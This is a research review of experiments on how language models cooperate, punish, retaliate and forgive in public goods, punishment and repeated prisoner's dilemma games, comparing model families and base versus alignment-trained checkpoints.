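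Llama's cooperation doesn't seem to depend on the threat of punishment. It contributed an average of 18.8 tokens in a single run where a punishment removed only 1 token, and 18.5 in another where punishing cost 3 tokens instead of 1.

The agents also had to explain their decisions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the explanations. Among the models that cooperated well, about 31% of the explanations for punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation, even though it was hard to retaliate against a particular agent because the experimenters changed the agents' labels every round.

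High-effort o3-mini had the highest ratio of any model, and its agents earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Agents free-rode in 29.52% of cases and chose the group without sanctions in the same 29.52%, which suggests that the free riders were the agents outside the sanctioning group. If so, nobody could punish them, and the agents inside the sanctioning group were punishing members who had contributed.

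### Punishment that fails to raise contributions

Teo, an independent researcher, tested punishment without a reward option in a working draft from June 2026. Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. After seeing the contributions, an agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others, paying 1 token per point to remove 3 from the target. Withholding all 20 tokens gained an agent 12, so four points canceled the gain.

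Teo also ran base models, but the comparison of contributions with and without punishment uses the instruction-tuned versions. Adding the punishment stage lowered these models' final-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. The largest model contributed 8.0 tokens in the final round without punishment, which left plenty of room for an increase, but it contributed 7.5 with punishment.

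In the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The 32-billion-parameter model instead punished low contributors more, as a player enforcing cooperation would. Teo treats this pattern as unsettled because it changed with model size and with the prompt's word for punishment, such as "deduction" or "fee".

Agents showed little sign of retaliating. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. According to the prompt, targets would not learn who had punished them, so an agent could only have retaliated against the group or guessed who was responsible.

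The program that converts each reply into numbers records zero punishment when it can't find a number, so the recorded amounts are a lower bound. Teo argues that these false zeros barely affect the correlations, but random false zeros would pull a correlation towards zero, so the models may retaliate somewhat more than was measured. The false zeros could also help explain why contributions didn't rise, because a punishment recorded as zero can't deter anybody.

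Even without this problem, the effect on contributions would mostly show how models respond to the prospect of being punished. It wouldn't show that they are unwilling to punish others.

### Observers of an uneven split

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found models that punish readily. In its third-party game, one player divides 30 points with another, in one of six splits from 15:15 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can accept the split or pay to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a price of 0 to 9 points. The six splits and ten prices combine to give 60 decisions.

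The study had 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults. The agents came from four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues created 1,017 agents from each model, giving each agent the age, gender and psychological profile of one person in the main study. The large number of agents makes the estimates precise, but four is still a small sample of models.

All four models punished more often than people. Liu and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio, which is a model's odds of punishing divided by people's odds. The ratio was 11.7 for o3-mini, 34.8 for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished a given split 20% of the time, a ratio of 11.7 would mean o3-mini punished it about 75% of the time.

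For DeepSeek-V3, the preprint gives a regression coefficient of 18.33 and an odds ratio of 8.4, which can't both be right. An odds ratio of 8.4 corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.1, while a coefficient of 18.33 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 90 million. A coefficient that large can arise when a model almost always makes the same choice. The December 2025 version of *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats both numbers. Either number means that DeepSeek-V3 punished more than people did, but the size of the difference is unclear.

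People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed high, as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split. The aim of reducing inequality wouldn't explain this. Punishment after a 16:14 split leaves the divider with 0 and the recipient with 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even after a 20:10 split, the gap is 10 points with or without punishment.

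The models also gave less weight than people did to the price of punishing. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's choices from the split, the price and two emotion ratings, then measured how much each input contributed to the predictions. The price's contribution was 31% for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose. The people played for real money, but 10 points were worth only 0.10 yuan.

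In the main study, people and models rated their emotions after seeing the split and before deciding whether to punish. Liu and colleagues also ran the task without these ratings and found that asking for them increased punishment. Their coefficients imply that the increase in the odds of punishment was about 2.8 times as large in DeepSeek-R1 as in people, 5.5 times as large in DeepSeek-V3 and 86 times as large in GPT-3.5, but about the same in o3-mini as in people. The ratings therefore probably exaggerated the gap between people and three of the four models.

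*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave nearly the same 60 decisions to five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and compared the models with 54 people. It reports that the models punished unfairness and took account of both its size and the price of punishing. This is compatible with *Outraged AI*, where most models responded to the price but less than people did. The two papers aren't independent evidence, because Yujia Zhou and Zhen Wu worked on both.

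Zhou and colleagues also simulated a network of agents in which some received less recognition than others for the same contribution or bore a greater burden for the same task. The agents became less willing to help, and the decline spread through the network. Models can therefore respond to unfairness by withdrawing help as well as by punishing.

### Victims, observers and the effect of reasoning

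Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put the same models in the positions of both victim and observer. They compared five instruction-tuned models with reasoning counterparts in three cooperation games and three punishment games:

- **Dictator game:** the model decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the model keeps 100 points or gives them to its partner, who receives double.
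- **Public goods game:** the model and three others each keep 100 points or put them in a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally.
- **Ultimatum game:** the model names the smallest share of 100 points it would accept.
- **Second-party punishment:** the model and its partner start with 100 points each. The model gives 50, which become 100 for the partner, and the partner gives nothing. The model now has 50 points to the partner's 200 and can pay to remove 30 from the partner.
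- **Third-party punishment:** one player takes 30 points from another, who loses 50 as a result. The model can pay to remove 30 from the taker.

Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model. The prompts don't reveal whether more rounds will follow, so a model might punish in the hope of better treatment later. The table gives the average share for the dictator and ultimatum games. For the other games, it gives the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated or punished.

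| Model | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum: minimum share | Punishes as victim | Punishes as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 | 10% | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 42% | 16 | 20 | 7% | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 | 9% | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3 | 2 | 8% | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 | 10% | 90 | 95 |
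| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0 | 0 | 22% | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 | 20% | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 32% | 96 | 93 | 22% | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 100 | 64 | 28% | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 10% | 0 | 0 | 21% | 57 | 59 |

Four of the five instruction-tuned models punished the partner who gave them nothing in at least 90 of 100 trials. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models rarely punish. The exception, GPT-4o, fits the hypothesis well when it is the victim, since it cooperated in at least 95 trials and punished in only 13.

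DeepSeek-V3 did almost the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. It defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but punished partners who gave nothing.

Willingness to punish also didn't carry over from one game to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished the ungenerous partner every time, but it would have accepted an ultimatum offer of about 9 points out of 100. The partner's offence may have been worse, because he had just received a gift and returned nothing. The decisions also differ, since a model chooses a number in the ultimatum game but chooses whether to punish a specific act in the other two punishment games.

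In every pair, the reasoning model cooperated less and punished less when it was the victim. As observers, o1, Gemini Flash Thinking and Qwen3 with thinking punished less than their counterparts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished slightly more. Those last two also set higher minimum offers.

Claude and Qwen3 were each tested with thinking on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing GPT-4o with o1, since those two models may differ in other ways. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. With thinking on, punishment as a victim fell from 92 to 74 trials for Claude and from 96 to 57 for Qwen3. Cooperation barely changed in Claude but fell to zero in Qwen3 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game.

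Li and Shirado also changed GPT-4o's instructions to make it reason. In the public goods game, it cooperated in 96% of trials without written reasoning and in 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to review its first answer cut cooperation by about 58%.

They then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with no option to punish. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o responded to the free riders by reducing its contributions, the only response available without punishment.

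Reasoning models have higher ratios of punishments to rewards in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment. The ratio also rises when a model gives fewer rewards, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning models punish less as victims.

### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of models explains only a small part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-V3 assigned one punishment for every 20 rewards in the group experiment, yet it punished in at least 90% of Li and Shirado's trials and more often than people in *Outraged AI*. The studies used somewhat different releases of the model, all from a short period. GPT-3.5 is much older and punished more when punishing cost more, so its results deserve little weight. Without it, three models still punished more than people.

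Asking about feelings first can't explain all of the difference either. It increased punishment in *Outraged AI*, but Li and Shirado's models punished in 59 to 100 of 100 trials as observers without any emotion ratings.

OpenAI's models punished far more often as observers than as victims. GPT-4o punished in 98 trials as an observer and 13 as a victim, and o1 in 59 and 4. This fits Leng and Yuan's earlier result, in which GPT-4 never gave up points to punish a player who had treated it badly unless it was told that the player belonged to another group. A model trained to be helpful might treat an observer's decision as a request to judge somebody's conduct and a victim's decision as a temptation to take revenge. But the offences also differ, since the observer sees one player take points from another, while the victim has a partner who fails to give. For the other four instruction-tuned models,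 the two roles differed by at most 5 trials, so role can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 punished so little in a group.

The form of the choice is a more promising explanation. In the observer studies and in Li and Shirado's punishment games other than the ultimatum game, the model has just seen an offence and must choose whether to punish it. An agent in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment has 20 tokens, up to six possible targets and no particular act to judge, and it can choose to punish no one. Models punish most when the prompt presents punishment as one of two answers. But a choice between two options isn't enough by itself, since Leng and Yuan's GPT-4 also had one and mostly declined to punish.

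The group experiment was also the only one with a reward option, which let agents encourage cooperation without destroying anything. Teo removed that option, and some of the models punished high contributors. But Teo used different models, and because of the parsing failures, we can't tell whether Teo's models punished more than Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents did.

The observer studies present an unfair split in five of every six decisions, while the instruction-tuned groups produced no free riders. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between the two sets of results. Researchers could test this by adding a programmed free rider to groups of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 and running the game with and without rewards. If the models still didn't punish when rewards were unavailable, there would be a much stronger case that they are reluctant to punish.

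## Repeated play: what models do after a partner defects

Most language models stop cooperating soon after their partner does. In the largest comparison, of 25 models, no model cooperated more than a quarter of the time after its partner had defected. Some models do tolerate defection, but they come from several developers, and most are small or date from 2024 or earlier.

### Punishing a partner by defecting

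A player who answers a defection by defecting in the next round punishes his partner without paying a fee. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, this reduces the partner's payoff by 3 points if he cooperates in that round and by 4 if he defects again, while the player earns more than he would by cooperating.

Defection is therefore weaker evidence of negative reciprocity than giving something up to harm somebody. Whether a player who defects loses points later depends on the partner. Two tit-for-tat players who get out of step take turns exploiting each other, so each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. But if the partner ignores what the player does, retaliating never lowers the player's later score. The most informative experiments are therefore the ones where a player loses points by refusing to cooperate.

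### Extortionate and generous partners

Jung and colleagues ran such an experiment with five small models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programmed partners. The partners came from a 2014 experiment by Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, in which people retaliated against extortionate partners and kept cooperating with generous ones.

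Two of the programs are extortionate and two are generous. The stronger extortioner starts by defecting and never cooperates right after the model defects. It cooperates 69% of the time after both cooperate, and 54% of the time after it defects and the model cooperates. The more generous of the other two starts by cooperating and always cooperates after the model cooperates. After the model defects, it still cooperates 18% or 36% of the time, depending on its own last move.

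These probabilities determine how many points the model can get. In a long game, a model that always cooperates with the stronger extortioner gets about 1.9 points per round, while the extortioner gets about 3.7. If the model always defects, both get 1. By refusing to cooperate, the model gives up about 0.9 points per round and lowers the extortioner's score by about 2.7, the same one-to-three ratio as in many costly punishment games. The choice also resembles the responder's in the ultimatum game, since the model can accept the smaller part of a large sum or leave both players with less.

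Jung and colleagues measure the response in two ways. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The conditional cooperation drop, introduced earlier, is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after being exploited. On both measures, a score of +0.50 means a difference of 50 percentage points, and a model that tolerates exploitation scores near or below zero.

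| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| *Average* | *Instruction-tuned* | *−0.03* | *−0.07* |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
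| *Average* | *Reasoning* | *+0.29* | *+0.49* |

On average, instruction-tuned models seem to tolerate exploitation and reasoning models don't, but individual models differ widely. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, while Gemma cooperated slightly less. Olmo, a reasoning model, was less responsive than Gemma on both measures. The difference between the groups therefore comes from Qwen and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's model is built on an earlier Qwen model.

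A low score is also ambiguous, because a model could get one by maximizing its payoff. With each of the four partners, always cooperating earns more than always defecting, so a payoff maximizer that had worked out how the partners behave would cooperate until near the end and score close to zero. The prompt includes an instruction to maximize total score, so a model that gives in to an extortioner may be following that instruction. Llama's scores don't fit this explanation well, because a payoff maximizer would have no reason to cooperate less after mutual cooperation.

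A high score can come from moves that look like retaliation but aren't meant to punish anyone. In its written reasoning, Qwen often compares the expected payoffs of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, so Qwen defects. This calculation treats the partner's behavior as fixed and ignores how defecting now affects later rounds.

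To test whether short-sightedness was the problem, Jung and colleagues reminded two of the five models that the best strategy for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, while its cooperation drop barely changed (+0.93 to +0.91). It cooperated more steadily with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed with or without the reminder.

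After the reminder, Llama's scores moved slightly in the intended direction, from −0.12 to −0.10 on the first measure and from −0.28 to −0.18 on the second. The reminder seems slightly harmful in Jung and colleagues' analysis because they compare Llama's scores after it with the average of Llama's and Gemma's scores before it.

### Insensitive or generous?

Single-round games run by Jung and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma tolerated exploitation out of insensitivity to their partner rather than generosity. Generous models should also cooperate readily with strangers, but when the prompt said nothing about the partner's past, the instruction-tuned models cooperated in 20% of trials and the reasoning models in 60%. These percentages are rough because only 10 of the 1,010 trials gave no information about the partner.

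In the other 1,000 trials, the prompt gave the partner's recent moves and a reputation score from −5 to +5. Here, however, the instruction-tuned models did distinguish between partners, cooperating with high-scoring ones 37 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. The gap was 53 points for the reasoning models. Llama and Gemma may therefore be better at using a summary of a partner's conduct than at inferring it from a long list of moves.

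Jung and colleagues also formed groups of five copies of one model, in which every pair played ten rounds. In some groups, they told two copies to act as patient cooperators who answer a defection mildly and then return to cooperation. Cooperation among the other three copies, which now had kinder partners, rose by 14 points for Qwen and 12 for DeepSeek and barely changed for Olmo, but it fell by 11.5 points for Llama and 9 for Gemma. Llama and Gemma, the two models that best fit the claim that models retaliate weakly, therefore fit the claim that they repay kindness poorly.

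### Twenty-five models after cooperation and defection

Affonso tested far more models, released between mid-2024 and early 2026, on 38 games. Ten are cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Affonso gave the models the full history of play and the total number of rounds. Their opponents included programs such as tit-for-tat and always-defect. Sixteen mostly cheaper models also played each other, with five trials per pairing. The nine frontier models played only against programs, once against each program in each game.

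The table lists the models roughly in order of release within each developer. All rates are percentages and pool the cooperation games.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
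| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| **Google** | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
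| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| **Others** | | | |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 |

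The models vary widely in how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates, from 2.1% to 92.8% of the time. They vary much less after a partner defects, when the rate of cooperation (the forgiveness rate) never exceeds 24.1% and is below 10% for 20 of the 25 models. The hypothesis predicts that both rates will be high, which is not true of any model. GPT-4o Mini comes closest, but it still defected after four in five of its partner's defections. The four Claude models that repay cooperation most reliably rarely forgive.

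Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated, as the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did in Jung and colleagues' experiment. Affonso points out that a partner could exploit this by learning to defect. But Llama 3.3 was not very patient, since it still defected in 78% of rounds after a defection.

Forgiveness rates also count rounds after mutual defection, so a model's early moves better show how quickly it retaliates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round but in only 71% of second rounds. Several of the programmed opponents, such as always-defect, open with a defection, so this drop suggests that Opus 4.6 retaliates immediately after a partner's first defection. The other three frontier Claude models had almost the same drop.

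Affonso classifies the three Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders because their forgiveness rates are below 3%, and compares them to a player who punishes any defection forever. But a low forgiveness rate doesn't distinguish such a player from tit-for-tat, which also has a forgiveness rate of zero but cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Detecting a grudge requires looking at what a model does after its partner returns to cooperation. GPT-4.1 also meets Affonso's numerical criteria for a grudge-holder, but he lists it among the models that behave roughly like tit-for-tat.

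Reasoning had no consistent effect. Turning thinking on lowered the forgiveness rate slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 11.1% to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, forgave more than twice as often as DeepSeek V3. This weakens the idea that instruction-tuned models tolerate defection and reasoning models don't.

### The last round

Cooperating in the final round is like returning money in a one-shot trust game, because the partner can no longer respond. A model's choice in that round shows whether its earlier cooperation was more than a way to get the partner to cooperate in return.

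Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and final round. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell from 47% to 1.5%. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, about the same as in the round before, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were similar. But Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell from 61% to 32%.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not be applying the argument for defecting at the end of the game. If he is right, they resemble the reciprocator described earlier, since they also answer defection with defection. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 look more like payoff maximisers who cooperate only while the partner can still retaliate.

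### Partners who defect once or at random

The simplest test of a grudge is a partner who defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, ran this test on several models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected in the first round. The result held when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the story or the length of the game. Both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds under nearly all variations of labels and units.

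GPT-4 may have defected to earn more points rather than to punish its partner. In this version of the game, a player whose partner cooperates earns 10 points by defecting and 8 by cooperating. The programmed partner cooperated in the nine remaining rounds whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting in all of them was worth 90 points, against 72 for cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round.

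In the 2023 preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, GPT-4 started to cooperate again in round 3 when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Greed doesn't explain this, because that sentence didn't make the partner any harder to exploit. GPT-4 may have treated a possible accident differently from a deliberate defection, as a reciprocator would, or it may have read the sentence as a hint to forgive.

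In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT-4 players that had been told to care about fairness cooperated with each other almost all the time. Even then, when one cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated again in the next round only about 2% of the time.

Older chat models from the same period were more tolerant, though only of partners who mostly cooperated. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first checked that the models understood the rules and could read the history, then ran each game 100 times. These partners never react to what the model does, so a payoff maximiser would always defect.

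Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners who cooperated in 40% of rounds or fewer. Its cooperation rose steeply as partners cooperated more, and it cooperated nearly all the time with those who did so in more than about 70% of rounds. Llama 3 was much stricter, cooperating almost always with a partner who never defected but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any other partner. Fontana and colleagues describe its play as closest to grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the partner first defects and never again after that.

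GPT-3.5 was less responsive than either. It cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with partners who mostly defected, but it didn't cooperate in every round even with a partner who did. As with Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, this looks more like a weak response to the partner's moves than forgiveness.

Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2's behavior toward a partner who always defected depended on how much history it saw. It stopped cooperating within 5 to 10 rounds. It then kept defecting if it saw only the last ten rounds, but if it saw the whole history, it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. They suggest that Llama 2 favors the positive-sounding option and has trouble using long prompts. *Coopshift* reports that other trained models did the opposite, cooperating less as the history grew longer. An experiment that stops after ten rounds would miss both changes.

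### Developers and generations

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that each developer's models have a recognizable style. They entered models in tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase the strategies that scored above average received more copies in a population of 24. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so the models couldn't plan for a known last round.

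Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which hurt them badly when many opponents were hostile, and in one tournament they died out. Anthropic's model was the most likely to return to cooperation after being exploited, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two played each other.

The tournaments produced almost 32,000 decisions, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and used few models. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, and only Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, from Anthropic. Affonso also found GPT-4o Mini more cooperative and forgiving than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this ranking seems fairly reliable.

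This patience doesn't seem to extend to later models from the same developers. In Affonso's data, GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5% of the time, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave 5.1% of the time, so later versions may have lost Claude 3 Haiku's patience, but the two Claude models were tested in experiments too different to compare directly.

Overall cooperation fell across successive OpenAI models and rose across Google's. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 and 6.3% for GPT-5. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Neither trend is uniform, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's decline is eightfold when Mini models are compared with each other. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline by comparing GPT-4o Mini with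 the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

These changes are mostly in how models treat cooperative partners. GPT-5 Mini cooperated after only 10.5% of its partner's cooperative moves, while Gemini 3 Flash did so after 83.6%. Both rarely cooperated after a defection. Between these generations, OpenAI's small models lost much of their positive reciprocity, while Google's gained it. Neither company's newer models became reluctant to retaliate.

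Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing that either company made a model doesn't help much in predicting how it will play. Anthropic's models are more alike, particularly in their low forgiveness rates. This may be partly because all six come from the 4.5 and 4.6 releases, only a few months apart, whereas OpenAI's span almost two years.

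In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told open models that their partner would change from round to round. Several models cooperated more than 80% of the time, while people in this setting cooperated 28.5% of the time. Since a model that retaliated would usually punish someone who hadn't defected against it, this result is stronger evidence of generosity towards strangers than of reluctance to punish.

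"Reluctant to retaliate" therefore fairly describes some individual models, but not aligned models in general, any developer's whole line, or any single generation. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were unforgiving at a time when Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were more tolerant. Among models from 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek R1 and Ministral 14B still forgave more than a fifth of defections.

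## The same models before and after alignment training

Experiments that follow one model through its training don't support the idea that alignment training makes models generally kinder and more forgiving. In *Coopshift*, which tested seven model families, the alignment-trained versions cooperated less on average than their base models in long games. Much of that gap comes from three base models that cooperated almost every time, regardless of the payoffs. *Coopshift* doesn't let models give up part of their own payoff to punish another player, so it can't show whether alignment training makes them reluctant to do so.

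### Checkpoints instead of products

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, which differ in pretraining text and design as well as alignment training. We also can't tell from their behavior how their base models behaved.

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Two checkpoints of the same model share their pretraining, so if they play differently under the same prompt, the training between them is the likely cause. But one stage of training changes many things at once, including the examples, the reward and the expected prompt format, so comparing checkpoints may not show which of these changed the model's play.

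Prompts also complicate the comparison, because a base model continues a document while an assistant answers a request. The base model may not respond as intended to a prompt written for the assistant, but if experimenters give it a different one, they can't be sure that training explains any difference in behavior.

### Seven families in long games

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Outraged AI*, tested families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each family has a base version, a supervised fine-tuned version and an optimised version. To produce the optimised version, four families used direct preference optimisation, two used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DeepSeekMath used group relative policy optimisation.

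Copies of one checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and the aim as earning points over the long run. It included either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. In six of the seven games, players choose between two actions, one of which counts as cooperative. The table gives average cooperation in five of these six games, with 40 rounds visible and the payoffs that favour cooperation most.

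| Game | What cooperating means | Base | Supervised | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contributing to a shared pot | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Common-pool resource | Taking little from a shared resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Donation | Paying a cost so that two others gain | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for something everyone gets if anyone pays | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
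| Assurance | Joining a project that pays only if enough players join | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

The proportional fall is largest in the donation game. At these payoffs, each point a player gives up earns each of the other two players 1.2 points, so a group that always donates does much better than one that never does. The ordering is the same in the sixth game, a version of the trust game, with both trained versions below the base version on average.

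The seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, shows the opposite result. Two players each claim an amount of money. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the player who claimed it and minus a penalty for the other. Their combined payoff is highest when both claim the maximum, but each can gain by claiming slightly less. On a scale from 0 (the lowest claim) to 100 (the highest), base models claimed about 40, supervised models 67 and optimised models 63.

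### Base models that cooperate whatever the payoffs

The base models differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. These are the results for each family in the donation and public goods games, again with 40 rounds visible and the most favourable payoffs. Each cell gives the percentages for the base, supervised and optimised versions, in that order.

| Family | Donation | Public goods |
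|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.7 → 7.8 → 3.4 | 99.8 → 40.7 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 95.9 → 12.0 → 5.8 | 98.6 → 35.6 → 3.8 |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | 91.4 → 15.8 → 7.3 | 98.5 → 50.6 → 45.4 |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | 47.1 → 31.6 → 19.0 | 47.9 → 56.8 → 90.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 43.0 → 37.7 → 41.1 | 36.9 → 46.4 → 54.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.2 → 1.0 → 1.7 | 20.3 → 8.5 → 16.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 1.0 → 5.5 → 3.3 | 16.8 → 63.9 → 50.7 |

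The first three base models cooperated more than 90% of the time in both games. Without those three families, average cooperation in the donation game falls from 23% to 16% over training, compared with a fall from 54% to 12% for all seven. In the public goods game, it rises from 30% in the base models to 44% in the supervised versions and 53% in the optimised ones. The remaining four families still cooperate less after training in the other two games, but the drop is 18 percentage points in the resource game and 8 in the volunteer game, compared with 44 and 35 for all seven.

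These three base models were probably not being generous. SmolLM2's base model contributed 99.8% of the time when each unit in the pot returned 0.8 to every player, and 99.9% when it returned 0.4. Consistent cooperation could produce these rates, but so could repeating the same answer label. In the traveler's dilemma, the same model claimed close to the minimum, which is the least cooperative choice.

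The trained models responded more to the payoffs. As the return from the public pot fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions fell by about 3 points in the base models and 10 in both trained versions. The base models are therefore a poor baseline for kindness, and some of the fall in cooperation after training may come from models starting to respond to the rules.

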